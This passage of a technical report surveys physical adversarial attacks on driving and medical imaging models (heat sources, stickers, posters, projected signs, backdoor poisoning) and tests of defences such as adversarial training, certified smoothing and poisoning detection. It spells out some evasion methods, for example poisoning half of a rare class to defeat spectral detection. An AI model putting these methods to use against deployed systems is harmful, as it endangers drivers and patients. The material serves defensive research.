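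Thermal camera software normally keeps pedestrians visible by giving more shades to the temperatures that matter. *The Heat is On* (Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that a heat source can make the software spread shades more evenly across the temperature range, so that pedestrians fade into the background. A second attack exploits calibration, in which the camera corrects for differences between its pixels every few minutes. A human-shaped heat source in view during calibration leaves an afterimage, which can appear as a false pedestrian minutes after the source has gone.

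The team mounted three thermal cameras on a car and drove at 40 km/h. To test the first attack, they drove toward a real pedestrian standing beside a heat source, starting from 50 metres away. To test the second, they drove 500 metres with the afterimage in the camera. The table gives results across three detectors.

| Camera | Real pedestrian missed | False pedestrian detected |
|---|---|---|
| FLIR Boson | 100% | At least 55% |
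| InfiRay T2S | 93% to 100% | At least 92% |
| FPV XK-C130 | 43% to 78% | At least 84% |

These rates are per image, and the team measured only detections, so they don't show how often a car would fail to brake during a drive. In at least one stationary test, the team set the Boson to behave as it would in a scene with widely varying temperatures, which favours the first attack. The XK-C130, which uses its own contrast method, missed fewer pedestrians, so the severity depends on the manufacturer's software. A third attack created reflections inside the lens and needed a heat source within a few metres. The team tested it on a robot moving at only 2.5 km/h, and it succeeded 24% to 76% of the time.

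Adding a visible-light camera gave some protection. In tests on stored images, the afterimage fooled one thermal detector every time, but it fooled two models that also used visible light at most 56% and 70% of the time.

### Attacks that would mislead any algorithm

An attacker who can touch the car can alter what reaches the sensor even more directly. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes a "perspective-shift" attack that researchers from Munich presented at the VehicleSec conference in August 2026. The attacker places a special tape over the LiDAR or camera. Like pulsed light or heat, the tape acts before any network receives the data.

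| Attack | Fastest real test | What responded | Needs a neural network's weakness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road poster | Speed not given | A detector | Yes |
| LiDAR removal | 60 km/h | LiDAR perception; Autoware tested at 5 km/h | No |
| Boards against three sensors | 32 km/h | Detectors, then Apollo's planner | For camera and LiDAR, not radar |
| Repeating pattern | Speed not given | Driving software, which braked | No |
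| Pulsed light | Stationary | OpenPilot's display | No |
| Heat | 40 km/h | Detectors | No |

Developers might be able to teach a network to ignore a road poster by training it on many examples. Retraining helps less when the sensor has already lost the information, as when noise replaces the LiDAR's points or a pedestrian differs from the background by only a few shades. A network might still use context to choose between two equally good stereo matches, but the three networks that Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues tested had much the same weakness as the conventional algorithms.

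Some of these failures can also happen without an attacker. Sara Rampazzi, who led the stereo research, told the University of Florida that the regular stripes of a fence, for example, can cause the same errors. Flickering LED lamps are known to disturb HDR cameras, and an ordinary hot object can reduce a thermal camera's contrast. Carmakers therefore have a safety reason to fix these problems even if they consider an attack unlikely.

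## Tests on commercial products

Most of the road trials attacked open-source driving software or detectors that the researchers had chosen. Manufacturers keep the design of the software in commercial cars secret, so outsiders usually have to rely on transfer attacks. Few researchers had tested whether these attacks work on real products. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found only two earlier studies that had tried sticker or poster attacks on a production car's sign-recognition system. Each study used a single vehicle model and ran each attack once.

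### Published attacks on four production cars

Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the US. To protect the manufacturers, they list five models without identifying which four they used.

The team chose stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. Missing a stop sign can cause a collision at a junction, and 25 mph signs usually stand near homes and schools. These were also the only signs for which earlier hiding attacks had transferred between models in physical tests. One car recognized only stop signs, two recognized only speed-limit signs and one recognized both, making five car-sign pairs.

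The researchers tested three published hiding attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, by putting stickers on signs. None of the original code was public, so they rebuilt the attacks from the papers and from conversations with the authors. On the models used in the original papers, the rebuilt versions worked about as well as the originals or better, so errors in rebuilding them probably don't explain the later failures. The researchers then computed each attack on two substitute models, which gave six versions and 30 combinations in all.

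The researchers tested each combination three times, driving the car towards the sign at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure in afternoon sun. An attack succeeded if the dashboard did not show the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or when passing a speed-limit sign. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
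|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% (average) | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The attack had no effect in any run for 28 of the 30 combinations. The other two worked in all three runs, and both targeted the stop sign in the one car that read both kinds of sign. Past results poorly predicted which attacks would work. RP2 had the lowest transfer rate in the original papers, yet one version of it hid the stop sign from that car in all three runs. FTE had the highest rate, and its inventors had reported success against an unnamed production vehicle, but it failed on all four cars.

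The overall figure of 6.67% fairly summarises how well these attacks generalise, but it understates the risk for the vulnerable car, in which two of the six versions reliably hid a stop sign. It also isn't directly comparable with the 51.6%, because the original papers generally counted frames, while Wang and colleagues judged each approach to the sign as a whole.

Three failed runs are weak evidence that a particular combination does not work, because an attack that worked half the time would still fail all three runs one time in eight. The 84 failures together are much stronger evidence. If all 28 unsuccessful attacks actually worked 10% of the time, the chance of 84 independent runs all failing would be about 1 in 7,000.

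### Signs that the car remembers

One likely reason for the failures is that many cars keep detected signs in memory. To test this, the team parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there until they had passed its position, however long that took. Ordinary tracking software, by comparison, typically drops an object from memory within about three seconds.

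Hiding attacks are harder against a car that remembers signs, because one detection is enough to defeat them. If the car has ten independent chances to detect a sign and an attack succeeds at each of them 90% of the time, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An appearing attack needs to succeed only once, so at the same 90% rate it would fail only one time in ten billion. Even at a 10% rate, it would produce a false sign in about 65% of approaches.

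Real frames are not independent, because a sticker that fools the camera at 20 metres will probably fool it at 19 metres too, and glare may spoil several frames in a row. If each attack either succeeded in all ten frames or failed in all ten, both attacks would work 90% of the time. The true rate for hiding would therefore usually lie between 35%, the rate for independent frames, and 90%.

Wang and colleagues turned the same reasoning into a metric that researchers can calculate without a car. They divide the approach into n stretches of road and measure fᵢ, the share of frames in stretch i in which the attack works. The estimated success of a hiding attack is

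f₁ᵏ × f₂ᵏ × … × fₙᵏ, with k = d/(nvt)

where d is the distance at which the model normally begins to detect the sign, v is the car's speed and t is the time the car needs to memorise a sign. The car therefore has d/(vt) chances to memorise it, spread evenly over the n stretches. For an appearing attack, the estimate is

1 − (1 − f₁)ᵏ × (1 − f₂)ᵏ × … × (1 − fₙ)ᵏ

The team applied the first formula to white-box attacks on stop signs, averaging over three ordinary driving speeds and values of t from 0.05 to 1 second.

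| Hiding attack | Average success per frame | Estimated system-level success |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP2 hid the sign in nearly every frame from more than 20 metres away, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, where the car would have detected and memorised it. An attack can therefore have a high average success rate and still rarely work at some distances.

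The estimates depend heavily on t, which the team could not measure precisely, knowing only that one second was enough. At 30 mph, the formula gives RP2 a success rate of about 15% if the car needs one second to memorise the sign, but only 2% if it needs half a second. Multiplying the rates also assumes the chances are independent, which probably makes hiding look harder than it is, especially when t is so short that each frame counts as a separate chance.

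The formula also suggests that the slow speed in the parking structure made the attacks less likely to succeed. Suppose that a car can detect a sign from 30 metres, needs one second to memorise it and faces an attack that works in 90% of frames. At 5 mph, the car has about 13 chances to memorise the sign, and the attack succeeds 24% of the time. At 30 mph, it has about two chances, and the attack succeeds 79% of the time. Some of the stickers that failed on the roof might have worked at normal road speed.

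Memory of stop signs cannot explain all of the results. The only car without it resisted every attack, and the car that two attacks fooled had it. Wang and colleagues call memory a possible major factor, but they could not inspect the software, so they leave the other causes open.

### Why false signs are easier

The same metric reverses the ranking of some attacks. In white-box tests, SIB's hiding attack worked in about three times as many frames as its appearing attack. With memory included, the estimated success rates were 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for appearing. Wang and colleagues calculated these rates from research models and did not test appearing attacks on the four cars.

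Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested adversarial posters on production cars in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. They used a text-to-image generator to make posters that resemble street art or advertising but that sign recognition systems classify as real signs. Each generation step favours images that fool a known detector and penalises those that look too much like the genuine sign.

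The team tested how cars from two leading brands responded to posters placed straight ahead or to one side. One poster imitated a 5 km/h speed limit sign and another a "children crossing" sign. The researchers drove past ten times in each scenario and moved the car away after every run to clear its memory. The false sign appeared on the car's display in 97% of runs.

Cars remembering signs would explain the contrast with 6.67%, but the two studies used different cars, signs and attack methods, so memory may not account for all of it. Ma and colleagues also report no runs with an ordinary poster to measure how readily these cars display signs that aren't there.

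The posters are not perfectly disguised. Of 121 people shown images from the study, 21% thought the attack image contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine sign. However, only 41% thought the attack image was likely to appear in daily life. A false 5 km/h limit on the dashboard is also less harmful than sudden braking. The team tested braking only in a simulator, where a false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs.

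### Attacks tuned on a Tesla

The attackers in these sign tests prepared their patterns on other models. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes an attack tuned on the product itself, a Tesla Model S with 2018 software.

The researchers first attacked the automatic wipers, which a neural network switched on when a camera image seemed to show rain. Because they had access to the car's computer, they could feed it altered images and read the network's rain score. A barely noticeable change raised the score from 0.01 to 0.82. Changes this fine were lost outside the computer, so the team displayed patterns on a screen in front of the car and used the network's scores to improve them. The final image turned on the wipers while the windscreen was dry.

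The team could make the car miss a lane line only by using patches so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them, and it concluded that the lane detector was robust against hiding attacks. Creating a false lane took only a few small stickers on the road at an intersection, and with Autosteer on, the car followed them into the oncoming lane. The researchers suspect that Tesla had trained the network on many broken or partly covered lines. That would make real lanes hard to hide, but might also make the network more likely to detect a false lane from a few scattered marks.

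Tencent Keen Security Lab also published Tesla's replies. Tesla said that a television in front of the windscreen was "not a real-world situation that drivers would face", and that a driver can easily override Autopilot and should always be ready to do so. The first reply is fair. In the second, Tesla relied on the driver reacting in time and didn't dispute that the car had steered the wrong way. The lab reported demonstrations without success rates, so its results don't show how often a driver would have to intervene.

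Projected or displayed images can fool a product without adversarial tuning. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi and colleagues briefly inserted a stop sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard, and a Tesla on Autopilot stopped in the road. Mobileye 630, a driver-assistance device, gave false notifications in response to similar images. Because the fake sign looks like a real one, the attack exploits the car's failure to check the sign's location or whether it is a solid object more than any flaw peculiar to neural networks.

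### A wrapped car and a roadside camera

In August 2026, the security professional Bill Swearingen and the video producers Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern and drove it past a roadside licence-plate camera made by Flock. Swearingen said they had proved the pattern effective, according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026).

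Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) gives a fuller account, in which the camera still detected the car when only the bodywork was covered. It failed to trigger only after the team covered the windows too, which blocked the driver's view. Covering the windows hides a feature that makes a car recognisable, so a plain wrap might have had some of the same effect. Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East (2026) that a pattern that beats one model often fails against several others, a problem the sign attacks also had.

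### One car, one software version

A product test covers only the version tested. Carmakers can change a model's software overnight, and an update that improves ordinary accuracy may remove a weakness or introduce one. The Tesla results are from software that is now more than eight years old. Wang and colleagues reported their findings to all four manufacturers, but the paper doesn't identify the vulnerable car, so outsiders can't check whether its maker has fixed the problem.

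The number of products tested is also small. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign readers sold in the US in 2023. This figure counts all sales of five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four of those brands. Cars from the same brand may have different cameras and software, so 33.2% is not a reliable minimum.

A product may still be vulnerable after a transfer attack on it fails. The stickers that failed on three of the cars were designed using two substitute models, and the attackers never adjusted them after seeing how the cars responded. Someone who bought the same car could try hundreds of patterns in private and use only one that worked. The Tesla tests show that this kind of search can succeed, although the researchers had better access to the car's internal scores than an ordinary owner would.

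### Why marketed medical software is harder to test

The medical attacks in earlier sections targeted general-purpose chatbots, a competition-winning screening model, and models the researchers trained themselves. Those experiments don't show how commercial diagnostic software would respond.

Commercial medical imaging software is harder to test than a car, which researchers can rent. Vendors usually license the software to hospitals, and the licence may forbid reverse engineering or publishing test results without permission. A vendor has little commercial reason to give that permission to researchers trying to make its product fail. The model may also run on the vendor's server and return only a flag or an outline, which gives an attacker much less information than a numerical score.

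A hospital that owns the software could provide access, but sending altered scans through the live system might put false findings in patients' records. The hospital would need a separate copy for testing, which the vendor would usually have to provide. The vendor faces none of these obstacles and, because it has the parameters and gradients, could run white-box attacks on every new version before release.

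Until such tests are public, the car results are a reason not to predict much about commercial products from research models. Attacks that transferred well between research models failed on most of the cars, while one that had transferred badly worked every time on one of them. Nothing like sign memory can protect a medical model that reads a single X-ray, because an attacker has to fool it only once.

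## Controlled tests of defences

A test of a defence shows little unless it uses an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the defence and tries to get around it. Other tests show only that existing attacks fail, and a real attacker can design a new one. Most published defences have failed against adaptive attacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that these attacks evaded all ten detection methods that Carlini and Wagner examined, defeated seven of nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, and broke all thirteen in a study of defences published between 2018 and 2020.

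### How a strong-looking defence failed

In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called "ensemble everything everywhere". It makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, takes predictions from several layers of the network, and combines them with a rule called CrossMax, which limits the influence of any one layer. The defence held up well against AutoAttack, a standard package of strong attacks. When the researchers altered an image until the model classified it as a cat, the changes also looked cat-like to people, as often happens with robust models.

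Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the model with the official code and attacked it with a budget of 8/255. The table gives its accuracy on 100 images from CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| PGD computed on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% |
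| The same, with gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% |
| The same, with more steps and a different loss | 11.3% |

The defence hid the useful gradients without removing the weakness, a problem known as gradient masking. CrossMax and the random noise made the loss so jagged that the gradient at one point was little help in finding adversarial examples. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average, attacked that smoother copy and used the resulting images against the original model. To handle the noise, they averaged gradients over many random draws, much as attackers average over camera positions when designing an adversarial road sign.

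None of these techniques was new, and an existing check would have given a warning. The check rebuilds the model's last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then counts how often the attack finds one. The attack in the original evaluation found one only 60% of the time. Fort found that an early version of the critique also had a bug, which allowed changes ten times larger than the limit.

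### Adversarial training

Adversarial training has the best record under adaptive attack. The developer trains the model on altered images, chosen at each step to do as much damage as possible:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The maximum is over every change δ that alters no pixel value by more than ε. It represents an attacker choosing δ to raise the loss, while the developer adjusts θ to lower it. No one can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with PGD. With ten PGD steps per image, training takes about ten times as much computation.

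In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) used a version of this method on five sets of medical images, with a budget of 4/255. Under AutoAttack, ordinary models got almost every image wrong, while the adversarially trained models did much better. The table shows their balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class.

| Images | Clean | Under AutoAttack |
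|---|---|---|
| Colorectal tissue | 76.1% | 57.5% |
| Chest X-rays | 83.7% | 73.9% |
| Retinal scans | 72.6% | 59.0% |
| Abdominal CT | 73.7% | 67.9% |
| Breast ultrasound | 74.8% | 64.8% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 2 to 12 percentage points. On colorectal tissue, accuracy fell from 88.6% with an ordinary model to 76.1% with an adversarially trained one. A hospital that is rarely attacked would therefore accept many more ordinary errors in exchange for protection it might never need. The images were only 32 by 32 pixels, so the protection could be weaker on full-size scans.

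A second experiment by Mouton and colleagues helps explain the loss of accuracy. They altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary model assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled the image with that class. To a doctor, the images would have looked unchanged but mislabelled. A new model trained only on these images classified 59.2% of unaltered tissue images correctly, against 11% for guessing. The faint patterns that attackers exploit therefore carry diagnostic information, and adversarial training makes the model stop using much of it.

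In return, the adversarially trained models often coped better with ordinary disturbances such as blur and poor contrast. On retinal scans with such flaws, accuracy rose from 27.7% to 60.9%. This improvement may be a better reason for a hospital to use adversarial training than the threat of an attack, though ordinary training on blurred images might achieve some of it with fewer drawbacks.

The loss of clean accuracy also occurs outside medicine. *VanillaBench* (2026) found a substantial loss on everyday photographs, even when the models compared had the same architecture.

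Some medical defences add randomness to adversarial training, which makes them harder to test. Dhar, Zaidi and Haghighat (2026) report in *Effective and Robust Multimodal Medical Image Analysis* that their model, Robust-MAIL, beat six other defences on six datasets. But on all six datasets its accuracy was higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, for example 78.6% against 65.6% on skin photographs. AutoAttack includes improved versions of PGD, so it should lower accuracy at least as much. The most likely explanation is that the randomness, or the way the team ran AutoAttack, weakened the attack. The 78.6% figure is therefore poor evidence of robustness.

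### Training driving detectors

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026, *AdROD*) trained a road-object detector on stop signs carrying adversarial patches, then tested it on stop signs and other objects. They compared it with their own defence, AdROD. For each frame, AdROD randomly generates ten slightly different detectors, scrambles the input differently for each detector and merges the results. They counted an attack as successful if the detector missed the object, mislabelled it or located it inaccurately.

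| Patch | No defence | Trained on stop signs | AdROD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, RP2 | 70.1% | 15.3% | 18.0% |
| Stop sign, FTE | 85.1% | 18.7% | 21.8% |
| Person, rectangular patch | 68.5% | 67.6% | 17.2% |
| Person, square patch | 58.7% | 64.6% | 8.8% |
| Traffic light, wide patch | 72.9% | 48.3% | 20.2% |
| Car, patch in a fixed position | 91.3% | 61.4% | 24.7% |

Adversarial training worked on stop signs, helped somewhat with cars and traffic lights, and was useless for people. It also lowered mean average precision on clean images from 0.562 to 0.539. Even on stop signs, it did worse than AdROD against faint semi-transparent overlays, which the adversarial training had not included. A carmaker relying on it would have to anticipate each kind of object and attack. The good results on stop signs were also measured with patches computed on the undefended detector.

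Wu and colleagues tested AdROD against an adaptive attacker who knew how it generated detectors but not which random numbers it would use. Designing a patch against two sample detectors raised the attack's success rate on stop signs from 19.5% to 25.7%. With ten sample detectors, the rate fell to 15.3%, and the patch's success against the undefended detector fell from 62.1% to 22.2%.

An informed attacker can succeed against AdROD at least 25.7% of the time, and perhaps much more often. Success fell when the attacker used ten samples instead of two, which suggests that the search for a patch stopped too early. Wu and colleagues reason that hiding a sign from more detectors at once is harder, but ten samples give the attacker more information about AdROD, and the attacker could always ignore eight of them. Zhang and colleagues used up to 100 random draws to break their target.

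Changing the detector's architecture has not solved the problem either. According to *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a design called RobustDet beats two adversarial training methods on both clean and altered images, but its mean average precision still falls by at least 20 points under attack.

### Cleaning or rejecting the input

To avoid retraining, some defences leave the model unchanged and filter the image first. *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound* (Dietrich and McShannon, 2026) tested three such defences against two attacks on a U-Net that outlines thyroid nodules. One attack added noise resembling the natural speckle of ultrasound, mostly near the edge of the model's outline. The other shifted the phase of the medium-sized wave patterns that make up tissue texture. Each attack could query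 the model up to 500 times per image.

One defence averaged the model's predictions over five randomly resized and blurred copies of each image. The second used a fixed blur and a filter that removes isolated specks. The third made five copies with small random shifts, noise and other changes, and gave more weight to predictions that agreed with the majority. The table gives average Dice scores on 31 nodules.

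| Defence | Speckle attack | Frequency attack |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| None | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Random resizing and blurring | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Fixed denoising | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Weighted vote of five copies | 0.55 | 0.66 |

Against the speckle attack, fixed denoising recovered about 36% of the lost Dice score, and the other defences recovered slightly less. Against the frequency attack, no defence produced a statistically significant improvement. On filtered images, the model marked more of the nodule but also more healthy tissue, and these effects largely cancelled out. Dietrich and McShannon call this result inconclusive because, with 31 images, the test had less than a 5% chance of detecting effects as small as those they saw. On clean images, none of the defences lowered the average score by more than about 0.003.

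The attacks had one unrealistic advantage, because they used the radiologists' correct outline to judge each attempt. They also had a serious handicap, because Dietrich and McShannon computed them on the undefended model and then applied the defences. The attacks need only the model's output, so Dietrich and McShannon could easily have run the same search on the defended system. Until someone does this adaptive test, even the 36% recovery may be too optimistic.

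Filters for road scenes also work against some attacks but not others. In tests by Wu and colleagues, JPEG compression did almost nothing against patches. A filter that smooths areas of sharp contrast cut one stop-sign attack's success rate from 72.8% to 52.1%, but a smooth-textured patch succeeded slightly more often with the filter (41.4%) than without it (37.5%). The filter also lowered precision on clean images from 0.562 to 0.472. A method that finds and removes patches reduced the success rate of square patches on people from 58.7% to 12.4%, but had no effect on any of the four stop-sign attacks.

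Another defence is to reject suspicious images. *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* (Joel, Avesta and colleagues, 2023) compared this with adversarial training on sets containing equal numbers of clean and altered scans.

| Defence | CT | Mammography | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6% | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| Adversarial training | 75.8% | 66.6% | 87.9% |
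| Rejecting detected images | 75.6% | 76.4% | 74.1% |
| Both | 77.6% | 70.4% | 80.0% |

These accuracies favour rejection because they leave out the altered scans that the detector caught, while the adversarially trained model had to diagnose those scans too. On CT, the 75.6% is essentially the ordinary model's accuracy on clean scans. Rejection can still suit a hospital, where a radiologist can read the rejected scan without the AI, but a car has no equivalent fallback.

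The detectors missed the smallest changes more often than larger ones, and the attacks targeted only the diagnostic model, not the detectors. Yao and colleagues showed that an attacker who knows about a detector can evade it by keeping an image's features close to normal.

### Guarantees for small changes

Certified defences aim to end this contest by proving that no attack within a stated limit can change the answer. The most widely applicable method is randomized smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible guarantee. The system adds random noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, classifies each one and returns the most common answer. That answer cannot change if the attacker's alteration is shorter than

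R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely classes under the noise. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The length of an alteration is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes.

With two classes, p₂ is 1 − p₁, and the formula reduces to R = σΦ⁻¹(p₁). If σ is 0.25 and 99% of noisy copies get the same answer, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. The proof is based on the worst classifier that could have produced that 99%. For that classifier, an alteration of length 0.25 could lower the share of copies getting that answer to about 91%, and one of length 0.58 could lower it to 50%, where the majority answer might change.

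A radius of 0.58 is small for an image. Changing all 150,528 inputs of a 224 by 224 colour image by 1/255, the smallest possible step, gives a total change of length √150,528 / 255, or about 1.52. The certificate covers such a step on at most about 22,000 inputs, or 15% of them. Extending the radius to 1.52 with the same noise would require the model to misclassify fewer than one noisy copy in a billion, which is impractical to check. Stronger noise gives a larger radius but hides more of the image. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, with clean accuracy of 67%. At a radius of 2, these figures fell to 19% and 57%.

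Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023) extended the method to segmentation in *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation*. They added noise to each image, removed it with a generative model trained on everyday photographs, and ran an ordinary segmentation network on the result. The table gives the certified Dice scores for chest X-rays. These scores exclude pixels that the method could not label with enough confidence.

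| Radius | Lungs | Heart | Collarbones |
|---|---|---|---|
| No certificate | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.28 |

Large organs remain recognisable after noise is added and removed, but thin structures such as the collarbones do not. Small tumours might fare as badly, although Laousy and colleagues did not test them. Changing every pixel of these 512 by 512 X-rays by one brightness step would produce a perturbation with a length of about 2, three times the largest radius in the table.

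### Guarantees against patches

An adversarial patch, such as a sticker or poster, changes a few pixels by a large amount, so defending against it requires another kind of certificate. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) protects detectors by running them on many copies of an image, each with a different part masked. If one copy hides the whole patch but leaves enough of the object visible, the detector can still find the object. The system needs no information about the patch's location, size or shape. A separate procedure identifies which objects the system would detect despite any patch within the stated limits, including one designed with full knowledge of the defence.

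The guarantee covers only some objects. *DetectorGuard* (2021), an earlier system, measures certified recall, the share of objects that no permitted patch, anywhere in the image, could hide. Certified recall was about 60% for dogs with patches close to the animal, one of the system's better results, and the paper acknowledges that its values are limited. A patch over the most recognisable part of an object is especially hard to defend against, because masking the patch masks that part too. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, a patch on a car hid it from ObjectSeeker 91.3% of the time, the same rate as for the undefended detector.

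ObjectSeeker also took 96.6 times as long as the ordinary detector. At that ratio, it would take roughly 1.4 seconds per frame on the vehicle computer that Wu and colleagues used, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 20 metres in that time.

### Searching training data for backdoors

Defenders need a different kind of search for backdoors, because they may never see the trigger in use. Two standard methods analyse the features that a trained network computes for its own training images. If an attacker has added a trigger to some X-rays and relabelled them "healthy", that class contains both correctly labelled and relabelled images, which the network may process differently.

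The spectral signature method subtracts the class average from each image's features and finds the direction in which the features vary most. It then scores each image by its squared distance from the average along that direction, and poisoned images should score highest. Activation clustering simplifies the features and divides each class into two groups. This produces two groups even in clean data, so the software flags the smaller one only if it makes up no more than a set share of the class.

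*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) combines the two methods with equal weight and sets the clustering limit at 35%. The tests used small chest X-rays and CIFAR-10 photographs, with a white square in one corner as the trigger. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve, averaged over five runs.

| Images | Poisoning rate | Poisoned share of target class | Spectral score | Poisoned images found by clustering | Combined score |
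|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1% | 4% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| X-rays | 5% | 16% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| X-rays | 10% | 28% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 0.545 | 0% | 0.545 |

Detection was nearly perfect on X-rays but failed completely in the test shown in the last row, even though the backdoor worked 97% of the time. According to Tamang, clustering probably failed because poisoned images made up half the target class, so neither group fell below the 35% limit.

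Tamang does not explain why the spectral defence failed, but simple geometry suggests a cause. Suppose the clean and poisoned groups lie a distance d apart and a share s of the class is poisoned. The class average then lies sd from the clean group and (1 − s)d from the poisoned one. At s = 0.28, the poisoned group's squared distance from the average is about 6.6 times the clean group's. At s = 0.5, the distances are equal and the score can't separate the groups.

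An attacker could exploit this without poisoning much of the dataset. If a rare disease has 200 images in a collection of 100,000, adding 200 poisoned images would leave half of that class poisoned, but only 0.2% of the dataset. This would help an attacker who wants to cause false diagnoses of the disease, but hiding a disease usually means poisoning the much larger "healthy" class.

Combining the methods also helped less than it appears from the scores, since clustering alone found nearly all the poisoned X-rays. In the one run for which Tamang gives details, requiring both methods to agree cut the share of poisoned images found from 100% to 62%. In two of five runs on clean CIFAR-10 data, clustering wrongly flagged about 3% of the images. Tamang did not test triggers designed to evade detection, such as the frequency changes in FIBA.

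Both methods require the training data, which a hospital that buys a finished model rarely has. Such a hospital would need another defence, such as the prompt retraining that *BAPLe++* proposes.

### Checking sensors against each other

A vehicle can compare data from its sensors before relying on any of them. The software projects each LiDAR object into the camera image and looks for a matching box. It can also compare speeds with radar, or check whether an object has moved further between frames than is physically possible. A large mismatch suggests a fault or an attack.

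Comparing sensors works when an attacker changes one sensor's data without making it consistent with the others, as with false LiDAR points on an empty road. The frustum attack gets past a simple check because its false points line up with a real car. A stricter check could use the car's apparent size, because a car 15 metres away looks almost three times as wide as one 40 metres away. Comparing sensors does not help when every sensor's network misses the object, as with the altered traffic cone and the boards that hid a car.

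Disagreement between sensors does not show which one is wrong. If the car brakes at every mismatch, an attacker can stop it by disturbing any one sensor. Ordinary faults would also make it brake. At ten comparisons a second, a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 would produce between three and four false alarms an hour.

Checking detections over time requires only one sensor. AdROD can run its extra detectors continuously, or run only the ordinary detector and switch on the others when a tracked object disappears for three frames. The continuous mode takes about 13 times as long as an ordinary detector, while the on-demand mode runs at nearly full speed when nothing is wrong. In a trial with a printed patch on a stop sign, the attack succeeded in 5.8% of frames in on-demand mode and 2.5% in continuous mode. In a separate test from a vehicle travelling at 20 km/h, the success rates were about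 34% in on-demand mode and 22% to 31% in continuous mode, compared with 72% to 76% for an undefended detector.

The printed patch had no effect beyond 12 metres, so the tracker had already detected the sign when the attack began. If a patch worked from the moment the sign came into view, the tracker would have no earlier detection and could not flag the sign as missing. Sign memory in production cars has the same limitation.

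### Signing images at the source

A digital signature can show that no one has altered a file since a particular device signed it. The scanner computes a short code from the image and signs it with a secret key. The hospital's software recomputes the code and checks the signature with the matching public key. Changing a single pixel by one brightness step makes the check fail, so it catches the faintest adversarial noise as easily as a forged tumour. Unlike a radiologist looking for fakes, the check almost never raises a false alarm on an intact file, which matters when forgeries are rare.

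Digitally signing scans would stop an intruder on the hospital network from altering them unnoticed, provided the software rejects unsigned files and checks the signature just before the model runs. The signature must also cover the patient's identity and the time of the scan, or the attacker could substitute someone else's genuine image. Ordinary processing, such as resizing, invalidates the signature, so the software has to keep the signed original and repeat any changes itself.

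A signature on an image does not show whether someone tampered with the scene before it was captured. A camera would sign an image of a stop sign covered in stickers, and a scanner would sign an image of tampered tissue. An attacker who alters a CT scanner's raw measurements before the scanner signs the image would also get a valid signature, as would anyone who steals the key. Signing images does not protect the labels in a training set unless whoever assigns the labels signs them too.

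| Defence | Attack it covers | Cost | Tested adaptively? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, medical images | Noise within the training budget | 2 to 12 points of clean accuracy; about 10 times the training cost | Yes, with full access to the model |
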